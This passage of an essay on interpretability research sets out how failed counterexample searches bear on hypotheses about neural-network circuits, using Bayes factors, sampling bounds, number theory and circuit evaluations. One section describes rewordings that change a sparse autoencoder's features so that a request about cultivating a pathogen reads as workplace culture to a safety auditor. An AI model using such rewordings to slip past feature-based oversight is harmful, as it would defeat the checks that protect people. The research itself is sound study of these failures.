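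They suggest assessing a method's severity by trying it on systems whose design is already known and seeing whether it can refute false hypotheses about them. Their position paper does not report such a trial. For example, an experimenter could build 20 small networks that copy names by position and tell an agent that each network recognises the names themselves. If the agent refutes this planted error in 17 of the 20, the estimate of π is 0.85. The estimate holds for mistakes of that kind in networks of that kind. An agent might catch nearly every mistake about position and still miss most mistakes about long sentences, so the experimenter would have to plant both kinds.

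## How much a failed search should raise confidence

An estimate of search power, such as that 0.85, tells us how strongly a failed search supports H once we also know how often the searcher raises false alarms. In its odds form, Bayes' theorem is

P(H | silence) / P(not-H | silence) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(silence | H) / P(silence | not-H)].

The last bracket is the Bayes factor, the number by which silence multiplies the odds on H. As before, the numerator is 1 − α and the denominator is 1 − π, so the Bayes factor for silence is

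(1 − α) / (1 − π).

With π = 0.85 and no false alarms, the Bayes factor is 6.7, which raises a prior of 0.3 to 0.74. The table gives other values and includes a second, more sceptical prior.

| Search power π (α = 0) | Bayes factor | Probability of H, from 0.3 | Probability of H, from 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The Bayes factor is most sensitive to power when power is already high. Raising power from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the Bayes factor by ten, so anyone who claims a power of 0.99 needs good evidence for the second 9. Suppose half the agents of some type have a power of 0.99 and half have 0.5, and nobody knows which kind ran the search. The chance of a miss is then the average of 0.01 and 0.5, or 0.255, which gives a Bayes factor of 3.9. Averaging the two Bayes factors instead would wrongly give 51.

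A search with π = α has a Bayes factor of 1. For example, if an agent misreads its own logs and reports a counterexample in one search out of five, whether or not H is true, its silence is no evidence for H even if it ran for a week. If π is lower than α, silence is evidence against H. This could happen if true hypotheses tend to make exact predictions that noise can seem to violate, while false ones tend to be vague and hard to contradict. Otherwise, false alarms only slightly weaken the evidence from silence. With π = 0.9, raising α from 0 to 0.1 lowers the Bayes factor from 10 to 9. False alarms weaken the evidence from a reported counterexample far more, because such a report multiplies the odds against H by π/α.

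Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in an essay on the website Read the Sequences that the prior must lie between the two possible posteriors, because it is their weighted average. The search with a power of 0.9 has a 0.37 probability of finding nothing, which would raise confidence in H to 0.81, and a 0.63 probability of finding a counterexample, which would reduce it to zero. The weighted average is 0.3, the same as the prior. A researcher whose confidence in H would stay the same after a reported counterexample therefore cannot gain confidence when the search finds none.

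### Reach, exposure and report

Search power is the product of three conditional probabilities. Reach is the probability that the search includes at least one case where H is false, given that such cases exist. Exposure is the probability that a case it reaches gives a visibly wrong result, and report is the probability that the searcher then reports that result. If these probabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the power is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.50, and a search that reports no counterexample has a Bayes factor of only 2 in favor of H. For a Bayes factor of 10, each step would need a probability of about 0.965.

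Improving the weakest step raises the Bayes factor most. For this agent, perfect exposure would raise it to 3.6, perfect reach to 2.7 and perfect reporting to 2.3. The power can't exceed the probability of any single step, so with a reach of 0.8 the Bayes factor is at most 5, however carefully the agent reads its results.

Software testers split the detection of a bug in a similar way. According to *Goal-Oriented Mutation Testing with Focal Methods* (2018), a test reveals a fault only if it executes the faulty statement, the statement corrupts the program's state, the corruption spreads to the output, and the test checks the part of the output that is wrong. The second and third conditions correspond to exposure, and the fourth falls between exposure and report. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) counts a test that passes even though the fault has corrupted the state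 as a strong case of "coincidental correctness". *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) cites work on mutants, which are programs that testers have altered on purpose to check whether their tests detect the change. In that work, tests missed mutants mainly because the corrupted state never spread to the output. Experiments would have to show whether the same step is the weak one in tests of circuits, but the finding is a reason not to measure a search by the number of cases it tried.

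Multiplying the three probabilities gives the correct power only if each is conditional on the step before. Suppose H could be false in two equally likely ways, and reporting is perfect. The search always reaches the first kind of error but exposes it 20% of the time, and it reaches the second kind 20% of the time but always exposes it. Average reach and average exposure are both 0.6, and multiplying them gives a power of 0.36. The true power is 0.2, because the search catches each kind of error 20% of the time. An experimenter who measures reach on one set of errors and exposure on another can make this mistake without noticing.

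### Why repeating a search stops helping

The Bayes factors from ten failed searches, each with a power of 0.5, can be multiplied only if the runs are independent given that H is false, meaning that a miss on one run makes a miss on the next no more likely. Runs of the same agent with the same tools seldom meet this condition, because some errors are hard for that agent to find on every run.

Suppose that 80% of the ways H could be false, weighted by their probability, are detectable with probability 0.6 on each run, and that the remaining 20% are invisible to the method. The probability that k runs all miss is

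0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4^k,

and the Bayes factor is one divided by this. A single run has a power of 0.48, so someone who assumed independence would use 1/0.52^k instead.

| Silent runs | Bayes factor with a 20% blind spot | Bayes factor if the runs were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 26 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 692 |

The Bayes factor never exceeds 5, because if H is false, there is a 20% chance that no number of runs would find a counterexample. With a prior of 0.3, the probability of H therefore cannot rise above 0.68. Assuming the runs are independent would give 0.997 after ten runs.

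After three runs that find nothing, about 80% of the remaining probability that H is false comes from the invisible errors. A fourth run of the same kind multiplies the odds on H by 1.14 if it also finds nothing. A different search that detects half of the invisible errors and none of the others would multiply them by 1.66, even though it would have been a poor choice at the start, when its overall power was only 0.1. Any method that catches more than about 15% of the invisible errors would now raise the odds more than another run of the old search. An agent that has searched prompts three times might therefore do better to examine the weights, even if it is not very good at it.

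Real errors can fall anywhere between easy to detect and invisible. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studies language models that repeatedly attempt a set of problems, and its mathematics also applies to repeated searches. On any one problem with a fixed success rate, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. Averaged over many problems, that chance can shrink far more slowly, as a power of k, because a few problems with success rates close to zero come to account for most of the remaining failures. The paper reports this pattern for Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and for frontier systems on 159 harmful requests. One model, Llama 3 8B, had neither the cluster of near-zero success rates nor the power law.

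Suppose the chance that a run detects a counterexample depends on how H is false, and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The probability that k runs all miss is then 1/(k + 1), so the Bayes factor is k + 1. Ten runs that find nothing give a Bayes factor of 11, whereas ten independent runs with the same average detection chance of 0.5 would give 1,024. The Bayes factor can grow without limit, but doubling the number of runs only roughly doubles it.

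A search can also fail because the searcher is broken. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studies how a small chance of systemic failure limits the value of many agreeing results. One of its examples is the Rabin–Miller test, which cryptographers use to check that a large number is prime. Each round searches for proof that the number is composite, and a theorem guarantees that the round succeeds with a probability of at least 0.75 if the number is composite. The probability that 64 independent rounds all miss should therefore be at most 2^−128. But a memory error could flip the one bit whose change makes the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at 2.6 × 10^−13 for a machine that has run for a month. That is more than 2^80 times the theoretical bound, and further rounds do not reduce it.

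Their other examples show that more agreement can lower confidence. If 1% of police line-ups are so biased that witnesses nearly always pick the suspect, confidence in the suspect's guilt begins to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reaches 95%. Honest witnesses make mistakes, so a long unanimous run suggests that the line-up is biased.

The same can happen with silence when a working agent sometimes raises false alarms. Suppose each run of a working agent reports a counterexample with probability 0.6 if H is false and 0.1 if H is true, independently of the other runs. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the agent is broken and never reports anything. The Bayes factor rises to about 42 after seven silent runs, then falls to 13 after 20 and to 1.5 after 50. By then a working agent would almost certainly have raised at least one false alarm, so the most likely explanation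 for the silence is that the agent is broken. If a working agent never raised false alarms, the Bayes factor would level off at 100.

### What clean random samples show

Random sampling avoids some of these problems because its power follows from the sample size. If H fails on a fraction p of some distribution of inputs, n independent samples contain no failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 samples with no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that H fails on less than 0.3% of the distribution.

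This bound assumes that the experimenter would recognise every failure. If exposure and report together catch only 63% of the failures sampled, as with the figures of 0.7 and 0.9 above, the bound rises to 0.48%. The bound also assumes independent samples. If an agent writes 20 sentences and makes 50 versions of each by changing the names, it has 1,000 prompts but only 20 samples of sentence structure. If H fails on certain structures, the 95% bound on how common they are is about 14%.

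The same data support a universal claim much less. Suppose the only serious alternative to "H holds on every input" is that H fails on one input in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including such an input, so the Bayes factor is 1.01, and a prior of 0.3 rises to 0.302. A 95% chance of finding a failure would require about 300,000 samples. A sample of 1,000 is therefore enough for someone who needs only the approximate claim, but far too small to rule out a rare and dangerous exception.

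How much a clean search supports the universal claim depends on how often H would fail if it were false. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, 1,000 clean samples give a Bayes factor of 1,001, by the same calculation as for the repeated runs above. But that assumption treats a failure rate near one half as no less likely than one near zero, and a researcher would normally have discarded a hypothesis that fails half the time before starting a formal search. If the failure rate is instead equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one in a million and one, 1,000 clean samples give a Bayes factor of about 2.2, and 10,000 give about 3.4. The second assumption seems more realistic for a hypothesis that has already passed informal checks.

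### Pólya, Mertens and exceptions out of range

In number theory, searches far larger than any agent's have still proved little. In 1919 George Pólya considered a running total over the whole numbers, in which each number adds 1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number. The conjecture named after him is that the total is never positive from 2 onwards. The evidence at first consisted of calculations up to 1,500 (Humphries, 2011, *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture*). C. Brian Haselgrove announced a disproof in 1958, and Minoru Tanaka later showed that the smallest counterexample is 906,150,257, so a search of the first 900 million numbers would have found none.

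Counterexamples to this conjecture are not especially rare in the long run. Humphries proves, assuming the Riemann hypothesis and two other unproven statements, that they make up a positive share of all numbers, measured on a logarithmic scale. The early searches missed them because even the smallest counterexample is a large number. The 3/n bound would not have helped, because the first 1,500 numbers are not a random sample of any larger set.

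Mathematicians had reason to doubt the conjecture before anyone found an exception, because Albert Ingham had shown that it would imply an unlikely arithmetical relation among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern the distribution of the primes. Similar reasoning distinguishes two variants of the conjecture with almost identical search records. When each number n contributes its plus or minus sign divided by the fourth root of n, the total stays negative from 11 up to 10^12. When the divisor is the square root of n, the total is never positive from 17 up to 10^12. Yet Michael Mossinghoff and Tim Trudgian conjecture that the first total changes sign infinitely often and that the second never becomes positive again. They expect different outcomes because the theory of the zeta function predicts exceptions to the first pattern beyond the range of the search.

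The Mertens conjecture is the more extreme case. It concerns M(x), a running total over the whole numbers up to x that adds 1 for each number with an even number of prime factors, subtracts 1 for each with an odd number, and skips any number divisible by a square larger than 1. Franz Mertens tabulated M(x) by hand up to x = 10,000 and conjectured in 1897 that its absolute value is always below √x for x above 1. *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function* (Hurst, 2026) traces the later searches. Robert von Sterneck computed selected values up to x = 5 million and proposed a stronger bound of ½√x for x above 200, which Gerhard Neubauer refuted in 1963 with a counterexample near x = 7.76 billion. By 2018, Hurst had computed every value up to x = 10^16, and none breaks Mertens's original bound.

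Yet Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985, without producing a counterexample. Kim and Nguyen explain the method in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (2025). If the conjecture were true, M(x)/√x would be approximately a sum of waves in log x, one for each zero of the zeta function. The waves usually cancel, but where enough of their peaks coincide, the sum exceeds 1. Odlyzko and te Riele used an algorithm for finding short vectors in a lattice to locate such a point, far beyond the range in which anyone could compute M. According to Hurst's *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture* (2016), M(x)/√x must rise above 1.82 at some point and fall below −1.83 at another.

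Kim and Nguyen prove that the smallest counterexample is below exp(1.96 × 10^19), a number with about 8.5 billion billion digits. It could in principle lie just beyond 10^16, but the computed values give little reason to expect that. Johnston and Trudgian (2025) report in *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* that these values stay below 0.571√x, apart from the first few dozen numbers. An earlier study by Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune suggested that the peaks of the ratio grow like ½√(log log log x). This formula gives 0.57 at 10^16 and does not reach 1 until about exp(5.15 × 10^23). Kim and Nguyen's much smaller upper limit casts doubt on the exact formula, but the formula still illustrates the problem with the search. Up to 10^16, a ratio that grows this slowly looks the same as one that has stopped growing, so finding no counterexample there gives a Bayes factor close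 to 1 between the two.

Enlarging the range refuted Pólya's conjecture and von Sterneck's bound, so it can be worthwhile. But the size of a search doesn't show how likely it was to find an exception unless one has some idea where exceptions would begin. For a circuit, the weights might provide that idea. If a head's attention score for a name falls slowly with distance, the head may fail to copy the name only in long passages, and testing a million short sentences would provide almost no evidence about that possibility.

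### Search theory for lost objects

People who look for sunken ships and aircraft estimate the chance of detection in each area before drawing conclusions from a failed search there. After Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, three underwater searches in 2009 and 2010 failed to find the wreck. French investigators then asked a team of analysts for a probability map that took these failures into account. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they made it in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*.

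They represented the possible locations by 75,000 points within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position. If point n has probability w_n before a search, and the search would have found a wreck there with probability p_n, its new probability after the search fails is

(1 − p_n) w_n / Σ_m (1 − p_m) w_m.

A failed search lowers the probability of the areas it covered well and raises that of the rest.

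The analysts put most of their effort into estimating p_n. In the first underwater search, ships listened for acoustic beacons attached to the two flight recorders. The analysts capped the sensors' detection probability at 0.9 because, in past experience, manufacturers and operators had tended to be optimistic. They gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of having survived the crash. The chance of detecting at least one beacon was 0.92 if the beacons survived or failed independently, and 0.72 if they always shared the same fate. The analysts thought a shared fate more plausible and settled on 0.77. They were even more sceptical of the aerial search, in which aircraft had seen no debris on the surface in six days. They gave a 0.7 probability that this search had been ineffective for reasons unknown to them, so its failure could reduce a location's weight by at most 30% before rescaling.

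The 2011 search began near the centre of the circle and found the wreck within a week, in an area that the ships had already covered thoroughly while listening for the beacons. Both beacons had probably failed. Because the analysts doubted the beacons, they had drawn a second map assuming neither worked, and the wreck lay in one of its high-probability areas. Stone and colleagues now think they should have treated beacon failure and the wreck's location in a single calculation. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) adds that a team that had ruled out the area as already searched would never have found the wreck. In the formula, setting p_n to 1 reduces a point's probability to zero, and no later search can restore it.

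In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Matthew Brewer criticises the probabilistic approach, objecting to the view that absence of evidence counts only when finding evidence was highly expected. Geologists and palaeontologists who study the distant past seldom expect to find evidence, yet they appeal to its absence. Brewer argues that these appeals are justified because they lead researchers to investigate auxiliary hypotheses. The objection works against a strict threshold for how expected the evidence must be, but a Bayes factor has no such threshold. Brewer's justification fits the Air France case well, where the silence was useful partly because it made people ask whether the beacons had worked.

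The same calculation works for a mechanistic hypothesis, with H and its rivals in place of the possible locations. The following example uses invented probabilities, again with a prior of 0.3 for H, and assumes no false alarms.

| Possibility | Before the search | Chance that the search reports a counterexample | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.30 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Other heads do the copying | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
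| The heads copy names only in short sentences | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Something nobody has listed | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

The overall power is 0.56 and the Bayes factor is 2.3. Finding no counterexamples nearly rules out one rival hypothesis and raises the probability of the claim about short sentences from 0.25 to 0.37. The next search should therefore use long sentences.

The last row has no counterpart in the Air France search, where the aircraft had to be somewhere inside the circle. Nobody can measure a search's power to detect errors that nobody has thought of, so the 0.5 is a guess. The guess matters only moderately in this example, where the probability of H after a failed search is 0.45 if the search could never detect an unlisted error and 0.54 if it always would. If unlisted errors had held most of the prior probability, the result would depend almost entirely on that guess.

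## Which inputs the search reaches

The guess about unlisted errors matters less when a search covers more of the cases where they could appear. That coverage depends on how the experimenter chooses inputs. The least demanding method is to sample typical inputs and report an average. The experimenter can also record the worst results in the sample, or use each result to choose the next input. If there are few enough possible inputs, the experimenter can run them all, and sometimes a proof can cover every input without the need to run each one.

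Recording the worst results takes almost no extra work, since the experimenter has already run the inputs. Suppose a circuit's predictions differ from the model's by 0.59 on each of 999 sentences and by 8.83 on one more. Someone who reads only the average, 0.60, won't suspect that the search reached a bad failure.

### The worst cases of three published circuits

Those two figures are the average and largest discrepancies that *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports for the IOI circuit on matched sentences. The paper also covers two other circuits. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model without MLPs, continues a Python function's documentation by naming the next undescribed parameter.

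Each of these circuits is a set of connections between components. For every connection outside the circuit, the experimenters replaced the signal from the clean sentence with the signal from a corrupted one, which is a form of resample ablation. They then compared the model's probability M(t) for each possible next token t with the circuit's probability C(t), using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

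D(M‖C) = Σ_t M(t) log [M(t) / C(t)].

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. If the model is almost certain of one token, the divergence is roughly minus the logarithm of the probability the circuit gives that token. A divergence of 0.59 then means a probability of 55%, and 8.83 means about one in 7,000.

For each task, the search used all one million pairings of 1,000 clean sentences with 1,000 corrupted ones. It also used a million pairs matched as in the original studies of the circuits. In a matched IOI pair, for example, the two sentences mention the same place and object, and only the names differ.

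| Circuit | Mean, free pairing | Maximum, free pairing | Mean, matched | Maximum, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The IOI circuit fails on sentences that look ordinary. In the worst pair, Sean gives a basketball to Tiffany, and the model predicts "Tiffany" while the circuit predicts "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only when a romantic object appears. When they grouped all the pairs by object, the circuit did especially badly on these two, though it also did poorly on some others.

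The other four of the ten pairs involve basketballs. But in all ten, the right answer is a woman's name and the corrupted sentence contains only men's names. Perhaps the model gets information about gender from outside the circuit. An agent could compare the two explanations by keeping the kiss and changing the names in the corrupted sentence.

Seven of the ten worst pairs for the docstring circuit share one corrupted input, a function whose parameters include "file". In most of these pairs, the circuit predicts "file" as the next parameter, although the word does not appear in the clean input. A wider analysis of the docstring results did not confirm any general explanation for the failures.

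Some of the figures for free pairing are doubtful. One of the ten worst IOI pairs has a divergence of 13.50, though both the circuit and the model rank "Allison" first. GPT-2 small chooses among 50,257 tokens, so any token ranked first has a probability of at least 1 in 50,257. If the model is nearly certain of that token, the divergence cannot be much above 11. The divergence and the listed predictions therefore cannot both be right for the same run. The matched pairs do not have this problem and are enough to show that the IOI and docstring circuits sometimes fail badly.

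### How many samples a worst-case claim needs

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also prove how large a sample must be to bound a high percentile of the divergences. Let x_p be the value below which a share p of all divergences lies. The experimenter sorts n independent samples from smallest to largest and takes the one at position k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ as an upper bound for x_p, where ε is a safety margin. The bound is too low only if at least k samples fall below x_p. Each sample does so with probability p, so the bound holds with probability

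F(k − 1; n, p),

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution.

With 59 samples, p = 0.95 and ε = 0.04, k is 59, so the bound is the largest value in the sample. It holds with 95% confidence, much as in the 3/n rule. Reducing the margin ε to 0.01 raises the required sample size to 1,282. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 requires 31,236 samples.

The freely paired runs reuse the same 1,000 clean sentences, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso count the million runs as only 1,000 independent samples. This gives about 93% confidence in a bound on the 99th percentile. The million matched pairs were drawn independently, so it is practically certain that no more than one matched IOI pair in 1,000 diverges by more than 5.34. The circuit could therefore survive as an approximate hypothesis that allows rare exceptions, even though the worst pairs refute the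 universal hypothesis.

None of these calculations bounds the maximum. However large the sample, the worst input in the distribution may be one that nobody drew.

### Why the greater-than circuit's survival is informative

The largest divergence for the greater-than circuit on matched pairs was 0.60, about a fifteenth of the IOI circuit's. In the ten worst pairs, all of the circuit's top predictions were permissible years. This result is stronger evidence because the same procedure had exposed failures in two other circuits, one of them in the same network.

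The worst freely paired cases also follow a pattern a researcher could have predicted. The clean year ends in a high number such as 94, which leaves five allowed completions, and the corrupted year ends in 01, which leaves 98. If the model spread its predictions evenly over the five and the circuit over the 98, the divergence would be log(98/5), or about 3.0. The measured maximum is larger, at 5.31, so the pattern explains which pairs are worst but not how large their divergence is.

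The matched run found a small discrepancy. For sanctions that began in 1520, the model's top predictions for the end year are 1530, 1525 and 1540, while the circuit's are 1521, 1523 and 1522. The circuit lacks the model's tendency to predict round numbers. This counts against the hypothesis that the circuit reproduces the model's predictions, but not against the hypothesis that it predicts a later year.

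Finding counterexamples for two circuits does not show how well the search would find them for a third. The greater-than sentences differ in little besides the event and the year, so the search had few chances to find a failure that depends on anything else. A researcher could estimate the search's power by planting an error in the greater-than circuit, for instance by removing a connection that matters only for some centuries, and checking whether the same sampling exposes it.

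### The limits of the search

The search sampled inputs from a fixed list and did not use its results to look for worse ones. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the list contained eight objects: a ring, a kiss, a bone, a basketball, a computer, a necklace, a drink and a snack. A million input pairs drawn from this list cannot reveal a failure that occurs only when someone gives a letter. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expect larger discrepancies on untested inputs, and ask what would happen if the input sentence said that Mary planned to give someone an atomic bomb.

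A defender of the IOI circuit could also call the free pairing unfair because components outside the circuit may carry information about the object or the place. Free pairing replaces that information with details from a different scene, whereas the original tests kept the object and place fixed. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the published explanation does not mention the object or the place, that the task does not require them, and that the corrupted sentences still follow the template.

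Their reply works if the hypothesis is that nothing outside the circuit affects the task. The objection is stronger if the hypothesis is only that nothing outside the circuit affects the choice between the names while the rest of the sentence stays the same. But the matched pairs test this narrower claim, and some contradict it. For example, when Jacob gives Stephen a necklace, the model predicts "Stephen" but the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob".

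### Circuits that change with the inputs

An agent could also extract a new circuit from new inputs and compare it with the old one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show that a difference between the two circuits need not be a counterexample. They used a copying task in which the input contains a sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model should continue with D. They divided the vocabulary of the Pythia models, a family of open language models, into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data. In a control condition, they drew tokens in proportion to their frequency.

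The experimenters extracted circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that repeatedly removes connections that have little effect on the output. They ran it three times for each combination of the five conditions and five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The 75 circuits differed in structure, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections that ACDC found in only one band also helped on the others. A core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model larger than 70 million parameters.

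Even repeated extractions from the same band gave different circuits. ACDC seems to pick one of many subgraphs that perform the task equally well. To find a real counterexample, a searcher therefore has to run the old circuit on the new inputs and show that it fails there.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also report how well their tests could detect a difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue indicated whether to copy from the prompt or answer from memory. Direct ablations showed that six of the trained models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit tests detected this difference. In the main study, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own band if the advantage was at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. A negative result is therefore only weak evidence against smaller advantages.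 The study did not look for specialisation by token position or by the features inside a component.

A searcher could also test an input on which the circuit fails and still see a correct output, because connections outside the circuit correct the error. Some evaluations allow this by keeping every outgoing connection of any component that the circuit uses, including connections that the algorithm had rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this practice can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

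Variation between circuits can help a searcher choose which prompts to test. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues in which circuits traced for individual indirect object identification prompts fell into recurring families. A searcher could try a few prompts from each family instead of a thousand from one. If the circuits for some prompts differ from the original circuit, that is a reason to test the original hypothesis on those prompts, but it is not yet evidence against the hypothesis.

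### Directed search

Random sampling seldom finds rare failures. A directed search can do much better if it uses information about the network to choose its inputs. The IOI study's greedy search for sets of heads was directed in this sense, although it searched over interventions rather than sentences.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for rewordings that roughly preserve a sentence's meaning but change the explanation of the model's activity. They studied interpretable replacement networks, which imitate part of a model using features that people can label. Some were sparse autoencoders, and others were transcoders, which receive the same input as an MLP and are trained to reproduce its output. They attacked these networks in five families of open language models by replacing one content word with a synonym, replacing all the content words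 before the target, or having a language model rephrase the sentence.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after each attack, as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For the GPT-2 sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym lowered the index to 0.27 in the worst layer, so eight or nine of the 20 features remained. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.05, or about two features. The features of Gemma 2 2B's sparse autoencoder changed less, with worst-layer values of 0.62 after replacing one word and 0.33 after rephrasing.

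In one paper's opening example, a sentence activates features for cultivating a pathogen. After a small change of wording, features about workplace culture dominate instead. A safety auditor who read only the feature labels would then approve a request they would have blocked based on the original features.

A change in the features doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong, because the new wording may have changed the model's own behavior. Ladner and Althoff found that the model's predicted next token changed for 21% of the single-word replacements. Synonyms can also change the meaning, since many words have several senses. To find a counterexample, the searcher has to show that the replacement network and the model differ on the same input.

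A directed search that finds nothing doesn't support the 3/n bound, because its inputs are not a random sample. For example, it might have tried 10,000 sentences that all resembled its first promising one. An experimenter should therefore test random samples as well, since these give an upper bound on how often the hypothesis fails, while the directed search is more likely to find rare failures.

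### Checking every input

For some tasks, an experimenter can test every possible input instead of a sample. Addition modulo 113, which researchers have used to study small transformers, has only 113² = 12,769 input pairs, and a computer can check them all quickly. If the network's outputs match the hypothesis's predictions on every pair, there is no counterexample to the claim about outputs.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked near the upper limit of exhaustive testing. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and ran them on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average, with about 13,000 errors per model. Exhaustive testing is infeasible for language because even a 15-token sequence from GPT-2's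 vocabulary has more than 10⁷⁰ possible versions.

They therefore tried to prove bounds on accuracy without running every sequence. Each transformer has one layer with one attention head and no MLPs. According to their explanation, the head attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. When a number increases by one, its attention weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 relative to the others. The positions of the numbers hardly matter.

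The first reduction in the number of cases is possible because the attention head's output is a weighted average of contributions from the numbers in the sequence. Gross and colleagues use this to prove that if the model answers correctly on certain simpler sequences, it must also answer correctly on the original. For the sequence 5, 9, 40, 12, the simpler sequences keep the maximum, 40, and the final number, 12, and use at most one other number from the original. Two of them are 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. The proof then only has to cover combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 64³, or about 262,000, along with the ways of arranging them.

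Shorter proofs replace parts of the computation with their worst possible values, a step that Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. If the model would still be right with those values, it must be right with the real ones. The cost of this method is that the worst values may be incompatible. For example, suppose the margin of the correct answer is f(x, y) + g(y, z). A cheap bound adds the separate minima:

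min[f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min f(x, y) + min g(y, z).

The two minima on the right may occur at different values of y, and then no actual input produces their sum. If g depends mostly on y, the experimenters can reduce the error by moving the average of g over z into the first term, so that only the small remainder needs a separate worst case. In the table below, this correction doubles the accuracy that the shortest kind of proof can guarantee.

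| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy guaranteed, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combine worst cases, with the correction | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Combine worst cases, without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% |

A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy means that the model makes errors on at most 4.7% of sequences. The actual error rate may be lower, and the guarantee doesn't identify the sequences on which the model fails. The proof covers four-number sequences drawn with equal probability, for one set of weights.

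### What a short proof says about the mechanism

The exhaustive check treats the network as a black box, so it would give the same result for any mechanism with the same outputs. A short proof is more informative because it relies on the explanation to avoid most of the computation. Some proofs replace the attention matrix with a simpler one in which attention depends only on the size of each number. These proofs gave tighter bounds when the real matrix was closer to that form. A high bound from a short proof is therefore evidence that the explanation captures something about the weights.

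Researchers have since used the same approach to compare rival explanations of networks that compute a finite group's operation, such as combining two permutations into one. A high bound supports the explanation used to derive it if the proof takes much less computation than an exhaustive check. A bound near zero is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be false, or it may be true but omit a detail that the proof needs.

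Proofs can also fail because small errors accumulate. Gross and colleagues found that approximating the whole attention matrix at once gave a small error. When they approximated each of its component matrices separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. The actual errors mostly did not reinforce one another, but nobody had a short argument for why. Gross and colleagues suspect that larger networks will often have this problem, so a failure to prove a hypothesis should not count as a counterexample to it.

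### Guarantees over regions of input

An image can vary continuously, so nobody can list all the versions of it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit agrees with the network throughout a region around each tested image. Let f_G(z) be the network's output on an image z, and f_C(z) the circuit's output when everything outside the circuit has fixed values. The guarantee is

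‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in the region.

The full network and a copy of the circuit receive the same input. A verifier, a program that computes limits on what a network can output, then tries to prove that the difference between their outputs never exceeds δ. If the verifier succeeds, no image in the region can be a counterexample.

A circuit can agree with the network on a few sampled inputs but not on the inputs around them. Across four image tasks, Hadad and colleagues built circuits with an algorithm that removed a component whenever the smaller circuit still agreed with the network on the sampled images. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of these circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the surrounding regions. When they used the verifier to decide which components to remove, all the circuits stayed within the tolerance and were only slightly larger.

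The stronger guarantee took much longer to obtain. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, building a circuit took about 50 minutes with the verifier and less than a second by sampling. The networks were also small compared with current language models. The regions contain slightly altered images, some of which would never occur in practice. For a hypothesis about ordinary photographs, the guarantee may therefore cover unnecessary inputs near each sample and no photographs outside the regions.

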